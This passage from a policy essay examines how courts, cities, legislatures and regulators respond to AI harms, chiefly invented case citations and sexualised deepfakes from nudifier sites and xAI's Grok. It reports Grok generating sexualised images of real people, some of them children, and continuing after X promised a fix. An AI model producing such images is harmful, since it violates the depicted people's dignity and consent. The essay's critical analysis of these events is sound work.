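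Florida's rule, like Ontario's certificate, could be evaluated by sampling filings from before and after it took effect, with similar states that adopted no rule for comparison. Suppose the share of filings with an invented case fell from 2.0% to 1.2% in Florida and from 2.0% to 1.5% in the other states. Better models and national publicity would have affected both groups, so the 0.5-point fall in the other states is an estimate of their effect. The remaining 0.3 points of Florida's 0.8-point fall would be the estimated effect of the rule.

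Researchers would need about 57,000 filings in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small at the usual level of statistical significance. About 4,600 per group would be enough if the rule had cut the share by a full percentage point more than elsewhere. Either way, software would have to check the filings, with people reviewing what it flags. Access is another obstacle, because even the federal courts' electronic records system charges by the page.

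Florida is also an imperfect test because several of its circuits had their own AI orders before the statewide rule replaced them. Filings from circuits that had no order would give a clearer result. Researchers should separate lawyers from self-represented litigants throughout, because a rule that works by reminding lawyers of a duty may not affect people who never see it.

New York may offer a better experiment because its model rule applies only before judges who adopt it. Researchers could compare filings before judges who have and haven't adopted the rule in the same courthouse, where local publicity and the available tools are the same. If the courthouse assigns cases at random, the litigants should also be similar. In the Tenth Circuit, researchers have until 1 January 2027 to collect a sample of briefs filed before the certificate existed.

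## Sexualised deepfakes: a city's lawsuit and a federal statute

A judge who finds an invented case in a court filing knows whom to question, because whoever filed it had to sign it. Sexualised deepfakes, which show real people nude or in sexual poses, are unsigned, so a court may not know who made them. Victims may not see a deepfake until classmates or strangers have shared it, and by then no court can have every copy deleted.

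Many of these images come from websites that alter photographs of clothed people. The sites run adapted versions of open-source image models, which anyone can download and retrain, so safeguards in a new release don't affect copies already in circulation. Courts can punish people who use the sites, but this doesn't shut the sites down. Fortune (2024) describes a Spanish juvenile court that gave 15 schoolchildren a year's probation over fake nude images of girls in their community, while the tool was still online afterwards.

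San Francisco sued the people who run sexualised deepfake sites, while Congress made it a crime to publish the images and required platforms to remove them.

### The city's lawsuit

On 15 August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 of the most-visited deepfake nude websites on behalf of the people of California. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). The city did not yet know who owned all of them, so it sued 50 unknown defendants along with five companies and one person. By March 2025, the San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) named five companies and five people across the United States, Britain, Estonia, Spain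 and China.

Chiu relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practice. A business can breach it by breaking another law, and the complaint lists several state and federal laws on nonconsensual sexual images. It also accuses six of the defendants of breaking laws on obscenity and child sexual abuse material. Many of these laws target people who distribute images, but the sites mostly make images and give them to users. The complaint therefore also accuses the owners of aiding and abetting their users.

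The city asked for $2,500 for each violation and an order closing every site the defendants run that can make such images. It also wanted the order to require companies it had not sued (domain registrars, web hosts, payment processors and login services) to stop supporting the defendants' sites once notified. This request matters most when an owner never comes to court. Riana Pfefferkorn told Fortune that foreign owners would be hard to reach, but that an order won by default could still close their sites.

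The first settlement came after nine and a half months. Briver, a New Mexico company that ran two of the sites, agreed to pay $100,000 and never to operate such a site again. A judge approved the terms on 30 May 2025. Three days later, the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) reported that ten sites were offline or no longer accessible in California, and that some registrars had cooperated. By February 2026 the number had risen to 11, according to Mantzarlis's interview with Chiu, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (2026).

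| Defendants | Location | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Briver and one individual | New Mexico and Illinois | Settled |
| Three companies | Britain and Estonia | The city expected to win by default |
| One individual | China | The city was still trying to serve the lawsuit |

Both defendants who settled were in the United States. Location does not fully explain who settled, since a Florida company with its main office in Los Angeles had not. But as one would expect, the city had the most trouble with owners who had little reason to fear a California court.

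The city did better at closing sites than at reaching their owners. By March 2025, the two sites that the city's complaint attributes to the defendant in China appeared to be offline, although nobody had served him with the lawsuit. According to the complaint, he would probably restart them unless a court issued an injunction. The count of 11 also does not show how many users moved to sites the city had not sued.

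### A suit against an industry

Chiu's suit is fully regulation by litigation, because it uses a court case to decide how, or in this case whether, a whole line of business may operate. The city chose its targets by their share of the traffic, and its settlement with Briver governs future conduct. The order it requested would also give registrars and payment companies duties that no legislature had imposed in those terms.

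Probably only a public plaintiff could have brought such a case. A victim who wants damages must first work out which site made the image, and the images carry no mark that identifies the site. The city avoided this problem because it could upload a photograph to a site, see what the site produced and sue over the business itself.

The usual objections to regulation by litigation are fairly weak here. Nobody could have thought it lawful to sell fake nude images of children, so the suit did not surprise those defendants with a new standard. The theory that a site aids and abets its users is less settled, especially for sites that refuse photographs of minors. The public could not comment on Briver's settlement, but few people outside the company had a legitimate interest in keeping its sites open. Registrars and payment companies have a stronger objection, because the requested order would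 bind them even though they were not parties to the suit.

The suit also covers less of its industry than the diesel settlements of 1998, which bound nearly every maker of heavy-duty engines. Opening a new image site takes only a free model and a web address, while making engines requires factories. An agreement with today's most popular sites therefore cannot work as a rule for the industry the way the diesel settlements did.

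### The Take It Down Act

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, nine months after San Francisco sued. The act makes "knowingly publishing" intimate images without the subject's consent a federal crime, whether the images are real or synthetic. The criminal provision took effect immediately, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Platforms had another year to prepare, and since 19 May 2026 they must give people a way to report an intimate image and must remove it, along with known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The duty applies to websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for users' content (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty and can seek up to $53,088 for each violation. The FTC (2026) also opened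 a website where people can report platforms that ignore their requests.

The Act combines advance and after-the-fact control. Platforms must set up a removal process before anyone complains, but they have to remove a particular image only after someone finds and reports it. Removal within two days is far quicker than a lawsuit for a victim who knows where the image is, but the process doesn't help someone whose image is circulating in private messages she has never seen.

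The FTC reminded large platforms, including Meta, TikTok and X, of the deadline the week before it passed, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. It then wrote to 12 sites that make fake nude images, as JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports. The FTC told each site to comply immediately, but said the letter was not a formal finding of a violation. The removal duty is poorly suited to these sites, because a site that delivers an image only to the person who ordered it may have nothing on display to take down, and the Act does not forbid it to make more images.

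Criminal enforcement has gone further. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that had published fake nude images of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). A seizure, like the registrars' action in San Francisco's case, takes a site offline without anyone having to collect money from its owner. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) described a flurry of prosecutions by July and a report that raised questions about the cases in which prosecutors had used the law.

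### False notices and free speech

Critics of the removal duty worry that people will use it against lawful images. The Act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, but a platform that refuses a valid request risks a penalty. Suppose keeping a disputed image online is worth $10 to a platform, and the FTC would penalise one in every hundred refusals of valid requests. Refusing a valid request would cost the platform about $531 on average. If it cares only about money, it will remove the image unless it is at least 98% sure the request is invalid, and few reviewers can be that sure within 48 hours.

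Supporters can reply that a request must include a signature and a statement of good faith, and that the duty covers only intimate images, which a reviewer can easily tell apart from a news article or a political cartoon. Wrongly removing a picture also does less harm than wrongly leaving it up, since a platform can restore a removed picture but cannot recall one that has spread. These arguments are strong for most false requests but weaker when the decision depends on consent, which a reviewer cannot see in the picture. An adult performer whose rival reports her work could lose income until the platform restores it. Congress could have reduced this risk by letting the person who posted an image contest its removal, as American copyright law does.

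Laws against the tools raise a different free-speech problem, because an ordinary image editor can often do what a dedicated site does. In July 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was suing to block a Minnesota law against such tools. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for the apps or for Musk, but he calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and expects it to fail under the First Amendment. The Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reported that lawyers expected similar challenges to Chiu's approach.

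The breadth of a ban depends heavily on its wording. San Francisco asked the court to close any site of the defendants "capable of" making these images. That wording would be far too broad for a general image editor, but it is less of a problem for sites that, according to the complaint, exist mainly to make such images. A legislature cannot confine its law to ten named defendants, so it has to define the tool or exempt products that have proper safeguards.

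### Grok as a test of speed

Widely used services also produce these images. In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and Grok's account posted the results there. Computer Weekly cites a study of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. The study found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of them, and about four-fifths of the images in that group appeared to show women. Some of the images Grok made in those weeks sexualised children.

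| Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| 2 January | India's IT ministry orders X to fix Grok |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, asks X how it is protecting users |
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia temporarily block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation, and two days later demands that xAI stop |
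| Mid-January | A woman sues xAI in New York over images of her |
| By 16 January | X says that Grok will stop undressing real people where this is illegal |
| January | The European Commission opens an investigation into X |

X announced its own change about three weeks after the images began to spread. By then India had ordered it to fix Grok, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot. The change also followed criticism from the UK government and campaigners, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). India's order and the two blocks were binding, but each covered only one country. X's announcement was only a promise, not a binding response, and it did not fully work. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images on request,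 even when users said the people in them had not consented.

X's promise applied only where such images were illegal, so people's protection depended on laws their legislatures had already passed. A statute could therefore affect what Grok did in a country even if no one had enforced it against X.

The formal investigations have been much slower. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this case, which left only X. Two weeks later Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok with their own accounts. In October it dropped the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content to concentrate on illegal material. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by then it had not issued even a provisional finding. The investigation's one concrete result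 was that X closed a gap in its age checks for pornography, which Ofcom said was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and it must let X respond to a provisional finding before it reaches a final one. That procedure is reasonable given the size of the possible fine, but it meant that Ofcom could not give victims a binding decision while the images were spreading.

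The European Commission had not decided its case either by 3 December, when the law scholar Vergnolle (2026) reviewed it in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle argues that the Commission already had a suitable law in the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and reduce them. X had published three such assessments. None mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. The duty existed before the harm, but advance control failed because X decided for itself which of its products to assess.

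Private plaintiffs have made more detailed accusations. Vergnolle cites an amended complaint alleging that xAI left out "industry-standard guardrails", and another accusation that it trained Grok on child abuse material. If these cases get far enough that each side must hand over documents, those documents could show what the company knew. Lytton saw the same benefit in suits against the gun industry and the church.

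### Bans on the tools

The European Union banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent before the Commission had finished applying existing law to X. The European Parliament called for the ban in March 2026. Negotiators agreed on it on 7 May, and it came into force in July with a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)*. The ban has applied since 2 December. Lawmakers passed it unusually quickly by adding it to a bill already under negotiation, which the Commission had proposed before the Grok episode to simplify the EU's AI rules.

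Companies may not put a system on the EU market for the purpose of making sexualised deepfakes, or sell one that lacks reasonable measures to prevent them, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains. The reasonable-measures test handles ordinary image editors better than a ban on everything that could make the images. Because the test is a standard rather than a precise rule, companies will want to know which measures are enough. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* invites comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban began.

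Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can also go to court. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks.

Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the biggest nudifier sites were still open to visitors from at least two EU countries on the day the ban began. He and Benjamin Shultz had tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a woman who does not exist. Eight removed some of her clothing and six undressed her completely without payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026). The only safeguard they found was a box where users confirmed they had consent. Shultz said the ban was still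 working as "a recommendation, rather than a prohibition".

The first-day test shows that seven months' notice after the May agreement was not enough to make most of these operators leave the market or add safeguards. A company with offices and staff in Europe would probably have behaved differently. The test came too early to show how well the ban will work once authorities start to impose fines.

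Burton reports in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes* that the British government confirmed in early 2026 that it also planned to ban such tools, and asks whether the ban would cover general systems like Grok. Platforms face separate duties to stop the images from spreading. In September Ofcom (2026) warned them that they had only weeks left to put the necessary measures in place.

### Hidden owners and unpaid fines

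Three of Shavell's four conditions count against lawsuits over these images. Victims rarely know whom to sue, many operators are abroad or have few assets, and money does not repair the harm. Knowledge, which usually favours lawsuits in his theory, favours them less here because a regulator can learn all it needs about a site by uploading a test photograph. His theory therefore predicts that advance rules would work better than liability against the dedicated sites.

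San Francisco's experience supports the prediction about money. At the penalty rate the city requested, the $100,000 that Briver agreed to pay would cover 40 violations. The average site in the original suit received about 12.5 million visits in six months. Not every visit produces an image, but if one in a thousand had led to a violation, the requested penalty would have been about $31 million for the average site.

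The evidence supports the prediction about advance rules less well, because a regulator also has to find the operator and make it pay. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, reports that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of the amount fined. The fines cover various breaches of the Act, not just sexualised deepfakes, but most of the companies Ofcom has pursued are small and overseas, like many of the owners Chiu sued. Some had chosen to register in places that require little information about owners.

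Anyone can open a website without permission, and an inspector can't visit and close it as they could a factory. A ban on such a site, like a citation rule, is therefore enforced through penalties after the violation.

Liability should deter xAI, Grok's owner, much better than it deters an anonymous site. xAI is rich and well known, and many of the images appeared in public replies from Grok's own account, so victims could tell where they came from. The company's quick promise in January fits that prediction, although fear of regulators, lawsuits or bad publicity could each explain it. But the prospect of lawsuits did not lead xAI to build adequate safeguards before the harm began, when deterrence matters most because damages cannot undo the injury.

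The most effective measure against the hidden operators so far has been to cut off the services they depend on. A lawsuit or a statute can do this equally well, since a registrar with an office in California will obey a court order whether a city or a regulator sought it. The method is weaker against some sites in the complaint because they accept cryptocurrency, which payment companies cannot block.

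Ofcom can ask a British court to make internet providers block a site or payment firms drop it, but only while the site is breaking the law. An operator can avoid an order by temporarily blocking British visitors. Griffiths suggested that Parliament allow orders against sites that could easily return, and orders that extend to copies of a blocked site without a new hearing. San Francisco also worried that the owner in China could bring back his sites, which were offline before anyone could serve him with the lawsuit.
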